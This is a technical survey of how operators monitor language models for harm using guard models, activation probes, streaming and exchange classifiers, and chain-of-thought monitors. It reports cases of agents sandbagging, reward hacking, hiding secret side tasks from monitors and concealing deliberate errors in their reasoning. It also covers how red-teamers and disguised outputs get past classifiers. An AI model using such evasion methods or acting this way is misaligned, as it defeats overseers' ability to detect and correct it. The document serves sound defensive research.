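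The next table compares both versions with DuoGuard, a guard model trained on texts labelled for harm. The false positive rate is for the SVM version at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful texts.

| Harmful texts from | SVM, AUROC | Mixture, AUROC | SVM, false positive rate | DuoGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.989 | 2.0% | 0.827 |
| Davidson | 0.991 | 0.987 | 3.5% | 0.895 |
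| CivilComments | 0.968 | 0.925 | 17.2% | 0.879 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.968 | 17.3% | 0.824 |
| OR-Bench | 0.934 | 0.911 | 25.2% | 0.931 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.759 | 45.4% | 0.682 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.758 | 58.5% | 0.801 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.828 | 68.0% | 0.775 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.728 | 87.6% | 0.853 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.679 | 87.6% | 0.842 |

The first three datasets contain toxic posts and comments. Across all six toxicity datasets in the paper, the SVM version's AUROC was between 0.963 and 0.994. On XSTest and BeaverTails, it barely beat chance, and DuoGuard did far better.

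Even the strong results may not carry over to real traffic, because two of the four features, recall and coverage, depend on the other prompts in the batch. When catching 95% of harmful prompts on four benchmarks, the method flagged 0.1% to 1.6% of safe prompts with all four features, but 21% to 35% with only precision and density. Benchmarks often supply hundreds or thousands of similar harmful prompts together, so each has close neighbours and a small ball containing few reference prompts. In production, a harmful prompt may be the only one in its batch. Its ball must then be large enough to contain k ordinary prompts, so it will also contain roughly the usual number of reference prompts, and recall and coverage would look normal. For rare attacks, the rates of 21% to 35% are therefore probably the better guide.

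### Harm or a difference in style

In nearly all of these tests, the harmful texts come from the named benchmark and the safe texts from the instruction datasets. OffensEval consists of social media posts, which a detector could distinguish from instructions without any information about harm. Such a detector might flag a friendly post about football as readily as an offensive one.

One of Ganguly and colleagues' own experiments shows how easily a detector can pick up a text's subject instead of its harmfulness. It used mathematics problems as the safe data and texts about philosophy, literature or cooking as the outliers. Nearly every method did extremely well, including simple ones that had failed on the safety benchmarks. Recipes are harmless, so the methods must have been separating the texts by subject.

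The multilingual results have a similar weakness. The SVM version's AUROC stayed near 0.98 in 14 languages, and the researchers conclude that harmful content leaves the same geometric signature in each. But a detector that flagged most text in other languages would produce equally stable scores. The researchers could rule this out by testing matched harmless prompts in each language. On WildGuardMix, where the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90, they counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, including those labeled harmless. A detector that had learned only the style of jailbreaks would therefore be credited for flagging harmless prompts.

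Differences in style do not fully explain the detector's performance. For OR-Bench, the researchers fitted the detector to 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts, and it still had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 on other safe and toxic prompts from the same source. The detector also separated AdvBench from Alpaca well, although both consist of similarly plain instructions. On 46 attack prompts disguised as innocent ones, it had an AUROC of 0.98, but these prompts came from a single attack method and may share a style.

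General embeddings therefore carry some information about harm, or at least about dangerous subjects. The detector performs worst on short, ordinary-looking questions like those in XSTest and BeaverTails. DuoGuard's scores of 0.84 and 0.85 on those datasets suggest that the text contains enough information to do better. A guard learns from labelled examples which differences matter, which a detector fitted only to safe text cannot do.

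### Information outside the embedding

An embedding can only reflect the text the operator gives the encoder. AdaptiveGuard reads user prompts, so it misses anything that depends on the answer. BeaverTails, for example, can label the same question safe or unsafe depending on the answer. Qiu and Li handled this by encoding the question and answer together, but their AUROC was 0.877, well below their results on datasets of prompts.

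Earlier messages can matter too. On multi-turn conversations, Qiu and Li's detector flagged 51% of harmless conversations when it scored each user message alone. Adding the earlier user messages reduced this to 22%, and the detector also missed fewer harmful conversations. The result depended heavily on how long they trained the encoder. An earlier version flagged every conversation, whether or not it saw the previous messages.

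A guard that reads only prompts also misses tool calls. If a user asks an agent to free up disk space and the agent deletes the only backup, the guard's embedding represents only the routine request. The operator could pass the tool calls to the guard as text, but would need to test it on them first, because a guard trained on chat prompts may not judge them well.

A separate guard also has no access to the policy model's processing of the prompt. A large policy model may understand an encoded request or a rare language that a small guard cannot interpret. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that a policy model's activations still carry a signal of harm when a jailbreak succeeds. A detector that read this signal from Llama-3-8B scored 0.888 on a weighted average of safety benchmarks, just above the guard models WildGuard (0.880) and Qwen3Guard (0.877). With Llama-2-7B,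 it scored only 0.752, so the benefit of reading activations depends on the policy model.

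## The case for watching the policy model's activations

A policy model has to process every prompt to answer it, and a probe can reuse that work. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 27-billion-parameter model performs about 54 billion operations per token. If an operator adds a second model as a monitor, that model has to process the text too. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the policy model could double the cost. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25%.

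Activations can also supply some of the context that a guard model misses when it reads only the prompt. When an agent is about to delete the only backup, for example, its activations can reflect the user's request, the earlier messages and the output of previous tool calls. The monitor also gets its score early. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) describes probes that return a label during the same forward pass that starts the answer, so the system can stop before the user sees any of it.

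### From a labelled text to a score

To build a probe, researchers run texts labelled harmful or safe through the policy model and save the activations. The policy model itself does not change. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ turns the sum, known as the logit, into a value between 0 and 1:

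p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had learned the weights (1.5, 1, −2) and the constant −0.5. The logit would be 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the estimated probability of harm, p, would be 62%. A probe on a 4,096-number activation works the same way with 4,096 weights. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a safe one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

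The best layer to read differs between models. *PRISM* (2026), which predicts unsafe tool calls, selected layer 18 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 21 of 34 in Ministral-3-8B and 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers usually train a probe on each candidate layer and compare the results on held-out data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison within the training set, so that the choice of layer cannot inflate the final test results.

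Choosing a slightly wrong layer may reduce a monitor's performance only a little. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on six layers of Llama-3.2-3B to recognise harmful prompts. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged only from 94.2 to 95.5 on validation data.

The choice of vector within a layer can matter more. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared the outputs of the two parts as inputs to their detector, which had an average true positive rate of 95.5% with the attention outputs and 82.3% with the feed-forward outputs.

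For a prompt, it is common to read the activations at the last token before the answer, because by then the model has processed the whole request. The exact position near the end seems to matter little. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared several positions between the user's message and the reply, and found that probes in the middle and later layers learned almost the same direction at every position.

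The operator can also add text to the prompt to create a better position for reading activations. In the *Cost-Effective* study, Cunningham and colleagues appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and read the activation at the end of the question. This suffix probe did about as well as one that scored every token of the prompt, but the added text raised its estimated compute from 0.1% to 3% of the policy model's.

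### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for turning its logits into a single score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six such rules. The table shows each rule applied to eight invented logits: −3, −3, 2, 4, 3, −3, −3 and −3.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all logits | −0.75 |
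| Last token | Final logit only | −3 |
| Maximum | Highest logit | 4 |
| Rolling mean | Highest average of any three neighbouring logits | 3 |
| Softmax weighting | Average in which each logit z has a weight proportional to e^z | 3.6 |
| Attention | Average with weights from a second learned vector | 2.4 |

The attention result assumes a weight of 0.3 for each of the three positive tokens and 0.02 for each of the others. In an attention probe, one learned vector determines how much a token counts and another determines its score. A word such as "research" can therefore shift the probe's output strongly towards safety.

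Averages work poorly on long inputs. If 900,000 more tokens with a logit of −3 follow these eight, the mean falls to almost exactly −3. The softmax-weighted average does too, because 900,000 tiny weights add up to far more than three large ones. The maximum and the rolling mean do not change, but every extra token is another chance for a harmless passage to produce a high score.

Kramár and colleagues saw both problems when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. The moving-average probe in the next table updates a running score at each token, giving half the weight to the new token, and returns the highest running score. MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned vectors and adds those scores. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and returns the highest average.

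| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for further tests. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also solved the problem, missing 1.3% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of harmless requests, but training it this way took 22 times as much compute.

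McKenzie and colleagues used shorter conversations and found a different ranking. Attention, softmax weighting and the plain mean did best, and the last token did consistently badly. They suggest that the evidence in their task was spread over the whole conversation. An operator therefore needs to test these rules on inputs as long as those the monitor will run on.

A probe can also learn which layers to use. Meyoyan and Del Corro's probe combines the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts labelled for toxicity, the probe reached an F1 of 73.5 on Llama-3.2-3B using simple pooling and about 3,000 trained parameters. A small attention mechanism raised F1 to 80.5 with 100,000 parameters, and a larger one raised it to 84.5 with 35 million. The largest version is about 1% of the policy model's size.

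The last step is choosing the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' probabilities were imperfectly calibrated, so there is no particular reason to set it at 0.5. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, then used validation data to choose the threshold and the best of the 100 probes. The validation data included traffic from a different Google product than the training traffic. Choosing the best of the 100 probes typically reduced the weighted test error by 0.003, while replacing the mean probe with the best design reduced it from 0.064 to 0.025.

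### Training for responses that are still being written

Reviewers label a whole exchange, but a probe that monitors a response during generation has to score each part before it has seen the rest. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph about household chemicals, and only one might turn dangerous. Ordinary training treats the shared opening as harmful in one case and safe in the other, which pushes its score towards 50%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to deal with this problem and brief false alarms.

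They first replaced each token's logit with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = (1/16) × Σ [w · ψ(t − k) + b], for k = 0 to 15

Here ψ(t) is the concatenation of all layers' activations at token t. Suppose the monitor averages logits over 16 tokens and has a threshold of zero. If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have −2, the average is −1.4 and the spike has no effect. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 1, the average is 1, which crosses the threshold. This smoothing is particularly useful during generation because a single score above the threshold at any point stops the response.

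The second change concerns the loss. Each position's cross-entropy gets a weight that grows with its averaged logit, so the total loss is:

L = Σ a(t) × CE(y, σ(z̄(t))), where a(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z̄(s)/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, y is the label for the whole exchange, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. The researchers set the constant τ to 1. If the averaged logits at three points in a response are −4, 0 and 4, the weights are 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%. The losses compare with those from equal weighting as follows.

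| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Safe | 1.58 | 3.96 |

In the harmful exchange, the low score on the opening adds almost nothing to the loss, so training no longer pushes that score up. In the safe exchange, the same late peak is a false alarm and the loss more than doubles. This matches how the monitor works in use, where one confident mistake is enough to cut off a good answer.

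The researchers tested the design on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get weapons-related information. Smoothing and the weighted loss each helped alone, and using both worked best. Reading fewer layers consistently gave worse results. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than their text classifiers did, which would matter to a service used by many chemists or biologists.

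In deployment, the probe replaces the 16-token mean used in training with a moving average, because the software then has to store only one number between tokens. Training with the moving average was not tried, so the deployed rule differs slightly from the one used in training.

### What a probe costs to run

The extra arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition for each number the probe reads. For a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues count 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each:

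2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

They compare this with Gemma 3 4B, a small separate model, which needs about 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token, or by these figures about 21,000 times as many as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues list different dimensions for Gemma 3 27B, 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, which would raise the probe's count to about 667,000 operations and lower the ratio to 12,000. Either way, the probe adds around a thousandth of 1% to the policy model's arithmetic.

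The estimate covers only running the probe. Researchers also have to collect and store activations for training, although this can be cheap for short texts. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. An operator may also want a stronger monitor to check what the probe flags. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the complete system, including a second-stage text classifier, adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor, which had no probe.

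### Recognising high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a probe trained entirely on invented examples would work on data from other sources. They trained it to detect high-stakes conversations, where the model's answer could have serious consequences. These include ordinary requests for medical or investment advice, so a high-stakes conversation is not necessarily harmful.

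The researchers had GPT-4o invent situations for the training data and write user messages for each, varying the tone, length, language and style. GPT-4o also rated the stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped examples with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8. They also used a word-count classifier to find and remove messages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the stakes. This was a precaution against the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found in other probes.

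The probes read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The test data came from six outside collections, including medical records, posts about mental health, conversations with tool-using assistants and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 across these collections, comparable to medium-sized language models used as text monitors.

The researchers estimate that their attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, while Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion to read the same text. They therefore claim that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute. This comparison counts no compute for producing the activations, which is correct only if Llama 3.3 70B is already answering the user.

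Real traffic would be harder than these tests, because half of the test cases were high-stakes and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes, although human reviewers mostly agreed with the labels. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe should send cases to a further check rather than act on users directly.

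The word-count filter did not remove every shortcut. One hand-written test message came from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery and asked if this was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". More generally, adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its AUROC.

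### Probes that do more work on difficult prompts

A linear probe adds up the evidence from each number in the activation separately, so it cannot represent a case where two numbers matter only in combination. Oldfield and colleagues add terms for such combinations. The second-order term covers products of two numbers, the third-order term products of three, and so on up to order n:

score = w₀ + w · z + Σ Σ λ(k,r) × [u(k,r) · z]^k, for k = 2 to n and r = 1 to 64

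Here z is the average activation over the prompt. The probe learns 64 directions u for each order k. It measures how far z extends along each direction, raises the result to the power k and multiplies it by a learned weight λ. The full fifth-order probe has 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear one. Learning a separate weight for every pair of numbers in a Gemma 3 27B activation would take about 29 million parameters for the second order alone.

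The researchers trained one order at a time and froze the earlier terms, so the first part remains an ordinary linear probe. An operator can stop the evaluation after any term. With limits of 10% and 90%, for example, a prompt that the linear part scores at 97% is classified immediately, while one at 60% goes on to the second-order term.

The table gives F1 on the WildGuardMix test set, with the layer for each model chosen on validation data.

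| Policy model | Linear probe | Fifth-order probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The gains are small overall, although accuracy on Gemma rose by almost 10 percentage points for both prompts about private information and prompts about social stereotypes. Stopping early often gave about the same F1 as the full probe and took little more computation than the linear probe.

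That saving is hard to notice in practice. The probe reads an average, so it runs once per prompt, and all five orders together take about 1.4 million operations, compared with the 54 billion Gemma 3 27B uses on a single token. An operator could therefore run the full probe on every prompt, and the added accuracy is a better reason to use it than the saving. The average also has the weakness with long prompts that Kramár and colleagues measured.

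Oldfield and colleagues then tried their Gemma probes on ToxicChat without retraining. Adding the higher-order terms reduced the share of harmless prompts that were flagged from 12.5% to 8.0%, but only 44% of the fifth-order probe's alarms were correct. Some of the false alarms came from differences in what counts as harmful. For instance, the probe flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels harmless.

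### Labels, weights and model versions

A probe learns whatever distinction its labels make. Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that a detector trained on a broad hate-speech dataset may flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures, and that users can't tell from its score why it flagged them. A company that wants to enforce a narrower policy needs a new dataset and a new probe. An operator who uses written rules, like Rozenfeld and colleagues' phishing rule, can change a policy without retraining, but still needs labelled examples of every element that the rules combine.

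In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and 1 million labels, to measure how many labels a probe needs. On many public safety datasets, 32 labels were enough for near-perfect scores, so they built harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one dataset, a true statement and a false one might differ only in whether a person served in the US Army or the Marine Corps.

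They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. For the all-layer probe on the true-or-false task with Qwen2.5 models, the lowest error a model can reach depends on its size N in billions of parameters:

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

With D labels, the error lies between this floor and the 0.5 of pure chance:

E(N, D) = E(N) + [0.5 − E(N)] × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

The next table converts the formula's predictions to AUROC.

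| Labels | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The larger model does better with 10,000 labels than the smaller one does with 100,000. These numbers are approximate, since the formula's predictions differed from the measured errors by about 0.03 on average and 0.115 at worst. The formula's constants also change with the task, the model family and the probe design. A probe that reads the last token at one layer needs fewer labels to get close to its best performance, but the all-layer probe overtakes it when labels are plentiful. An operator with a few hundred labeled examples may therefore be better off with the single-layer probe.

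Language models can supply much of this data. The *Cost-Effective* study used about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmless, that Claude models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. Many operators will find it harder to get access to the activations, which customers of closed models do not have.

Each probe is also specific to one version of one model, because the same position in an activation can mean something different in another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence by describing an activation through its angles to the activations of reference texts, called anchors. The angles give different models a common set of coordinates, even if their activations have different lengths. Without such a method, an operator who replaces the policy model can keep the labelled texts but has to run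 them through the new model, retrain the probe and set a new threshold.

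## The case for watching what the model writes

The policy model's output is the part of an exchange that can do harm. If a user asks for help with a dangerous plan and the model refuses, a monitor that reads prompts may raise a false alarm, while one that reads responses can let the refusal pass.

When a monitor that reads text raises an alarm, a reviewer can check the alarm against that text. A reviewer can also read the text behind a probe's alarm, but the probe may have reacted to something the text doesn't show. A language model used as a monitor can also write out its reasons. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that such monitors usually gave a good account of what an agent had done. A common failure was noticing a suspicious action but judging it harmless.

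The model's answer can also reveal a disguised request. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks got past a classifier that read only prompts, but often became detectable once the model began to respond. An attacker can try to disguise the answer too, but this tends to make it worse. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those results worries the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

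### Four kinds of output

The word "output" can refer to four things, and a monitor may have access to only some of them.

| Output | What it can reveal | When a monitor can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Final response | The information or advice the user receives | Token by token, as the model writes |
| Tool call | The action an agent is about to take, such as deleting a file | After the model writes the call, before the software runs it |
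| Written reasoning | Plans, motives and intermediate steps | Usually before the answer or tool call it leads to |
| Next-token probabilities | Words the model nearly chose | At each step, before the model picks a token |

For tool calls, the timing of the check matters most. If the software waits for the monitor to check each action, the monitor can prevent harmful ones, but every step takes longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that instead runs alongside the agent. It reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and can pause or end the conversation when it finds a serious problem. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

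Next-token probabilities can show how close a safe answer came to being a different one. Suppose the model gives a 55% probability to a word that starts a refusal and 40% to one that starts a helpful answer. If it picks the refusal, the text looks safe, but a user who sends the same prompt again has a 40% chance of getting the start of the helpful answer. The monitor still needs to know which words lead to harm, because the probabilities only describe words. Many API customers can see probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none, so the probabilities are more useful as an extra signal than as a monitor's only input.

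### Scoring a response while the model writes it

Most open guard models judge a response only once it is complete, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). A streaming classifier instead scores the response as the model writes it, and the software stops the response when the score crosses a threshold.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one for Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the predecessor of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. They fine-tuned a language model to estimate, after every token, the probability that the complete response will be harmful. One version uses the highest estimate so far, where z(s) is the logit at token s:

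p(t) = max over all s ≤ t of σ(z(s))

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the separate estimates at five points are 0.02, 0.30, 0.12, 0.71 and 0.40. The running maximum is 0.02, 0.30, 0.30, 0.71 and 0.71, so the response stops at the fourth point. Checking each estimate separately would stop it there too, but using the maximum changes the training. An early false alarm on a safe response counts as an error at every later token, just as it would prevent the user from seeing the rest of the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that this improved performance.

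A monitor can also score tokens in batches, as the newer Anthropic classifier does. Larger batches require fewer checks but leave more unchecked text between them. With a check every 50 tokens, a user who sees the text immediately could read up to 49 harmful tokens before the monitor reacts. The operator can prevent this by holding back each batch until the monitor clears it, which adds a delay. *SentGuard* (2026) does this with whole sentences. It argues that a single token carries too little meaning, so token-by-token decisions are unstable and cause frequent false alarms.

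The software around the classifier has to work too. During one of Anthropic's tests, an attacker appeared to have bypassed the whole system, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 English words, after the classifier had flagged the response.

Even a correctly built streaming monitor, like a probe that runs during generation, has to judge the start of an answer before seeing the rest. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this missing context causes streaming guards to block sensitive but harmless answers and to perform worse against jailbreaks.

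### Reading the answer with or without its prompt

An output-only classifier reads only the response, which can make a dangerous answer look harmless. For example, "Yes, you can safely mix those two" is a fine answer about two shades of wall paint but a dangerous one about bleach and ammonia. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, so it can distinguish the two cases.

Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier that first scores the prompt alone, then scores the response in the context of that prompt as the model writes. The software stores the classifier's computation on the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to reread everything for each new batch of tokens.

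They compared it with an earlier design that had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. In both tests, red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as thorough as the answer from a model without safeguards.

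| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Classifier that reads responses | A smaller internal model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Queries by red-teamers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
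| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half as high, but 15 failures are too few to establish a difference. If both systems had been equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have had 3.7 of the 15 on average, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the queries as independent, whereas a red-teamer may use thousands of them to refine one attack.

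The two systems also guarded different policy models. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because earlier work found that a system's strength depends largely on the strength of its classifier. By the same reasoning, the classifier's size should matter. The exchange classifier used a larger model to read responses, so the test can't separate the benefit of seeing the prompt from the benefit of using a more capable model.

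The exchange classifier refused about half as many production queries as the original design, so the improvement did not come from refusing more often. Its main drawback was that it used 50% more compute, but a later cascade brought compute use well below the original level.

### What written reasoning adds

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this chain of thought, which may show why the model did something. If an agent does badly on a test, for example, its answers alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

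*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the gain from reasoning as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the reasoning minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. An operator who already watches answers and tool calls needs a stricter comparison, because those may contain the same evidence as the reasoning.

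METR compared how well monitors did with and without access to an agent's reasoning. It gave AI agents a main task, such as a programming exercise, and a secret side task, such as installing a software package with a known security flaw. Other language models then read the record of each run, without the secret instruction, and estimated the probability that something was wrong. These monitors caught an average of 52% of the runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task when they couldn't see its reasoning, and 80% when they could.

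The missed runs help explain the difference. One side task was to count the odd numbers in a short list. An agent can do that entirely in its reasoning and then write a single digit into a notes file, where the digit looks like part of the main task. When GPT-5 acted as a monitor without access to the reasoning, most of its failures were of this kind.

The 80% figure depends on a loose threshold that let monitors flag 5% of innocent runs. The test also had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and nobody had trained the agents to hide what they were doing. Access to the reasoning made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's researchers had only summaries of its reasoning, and the monitors already caught it very often without them.

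How much it helps a monitor to see the model's reasoning also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 records of agents at work, and people reviewed the 2,690 used to test monitors. Access to reasoning was very important for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which means exploiting a task in a way its designers didn't intend. In one case of reward hacking, an agent that was supposed to speed up a model-training program passed off the original model as the trained one, which anyone could see from the code. Without the reasoning, though, a sandbagging agent's deliberate mistake in a calculation looks the same as an honest one.

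The best monitors detected reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.96 and sandbagging with an AUROC of 0.91. The sandbagging figure may be too high, because METR produced its sandbagging examples by telling a model to underperform. The researchers removed mentions of that instruction from the reasoning, but the model often still stated its plan openly.

OpenAI compared three monitors on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. All three saw the inputs. One also read the reasoning, another read the answers and tool calls, and the third read everything. The score combined the true positive rate with the share of innocent cases the monitor did not flag. The two monitors that read the reasoning scored substantially higher than the one that did not.

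That average covers several abilities. Some tests check whether a model mentions a hint that influenced its answer, and others check whether it writes out its steps. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that neither kind measures how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. The ranking was different in OpenAI's sabotage tests, which come closer to measuring that. Monitors with access to the agent's actions detected sabotage much better than those with access only to its reasoning, and a specialised monitor with access to everything detected almost all of it.

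### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

The main objection to these monitors is that a model's written reasoning may not be faithful, that is, it may not reflect what produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the reasoning to detect dangerous actions. Reasoning that omits a good deal can still expose a harmful plan, although even easily read reasoning may leave out the fact a monitor needs to detect one.

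Researchers often test for such omissions by slipping the correct answer into the prompt as a hint. If the hint raises the model's success rate, some of its correct answers must depend on the hint, and its reasoning should acknowledge this. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, calculate a score from this idea:

expected share = (success with hint − success without hint) / success with hint

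score = share of correct answers whose reasoning credits the hint / expected share, up to a maximum of 1

If the model succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 60% without it, at least 25% of its correct answers with the hint depend on it. If the monitor finds that the model credits the hint in 15% of those correct answers, the score is 15/25, or 0.6.

The researchers applied this to Ouro, a family of small models that pass each token through the same layers several times. They told the models not to mention the hint and doubled the number of passes from four to eight. The smaller model's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The scores changed little on five of the eight tasks. Extra computation inside the model can reduce what it writes down, but the effect depends on the task.

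Supporters of reasoning monitors reply that a difficult task forces a model to write down its steps. OpenAI tested this by asking Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it worked on software. The problems normally took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that read everything detected the secret work every time. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors sometimes missed what had influenced a model even when the model needed its reasoning to do the task, although the study covered only harmless behaviour.

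Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra for OpenAI on mathematics problems without letting it reason in writing. The institute estimated that Astra has a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

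Astra can also control its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol when told to. OpenAI instructed both models to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which read everything, caught almost none of the errors from either model. When the misbehaviour was instead an attack on a computer system, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write less and lowered that monitor's detection rate, but a monitor that also read its actions caught every successful attack.

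Operators who rent a model from another company may not receive its reasoning at all. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Without the reasoning, an operator has to judge the model from its answers and tool calls, which can expose an attack but reveal little about deliberate underperformance.

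## Whether activations tell a monitor more than the text does

A policy model computes its activations from the tokens it receives, using weights that stay fixed while people use the model. Anyone with the same tokens and weights could repeat the computation and get the same activations, so the activations contain nothing new for an ideal reader who has both. This is true even when the model's written reasoning is missing or incomplete and an operator might hope to find the rest in the activations.

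This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory: processing data can lose information about a question but cannot add any. Mutual information, written I(Y; X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let Y be the label a monitor wants to predict, T the tokens, W the weights, and H the activations, which depend only on T and W. Then:

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; T, W) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; W | T)

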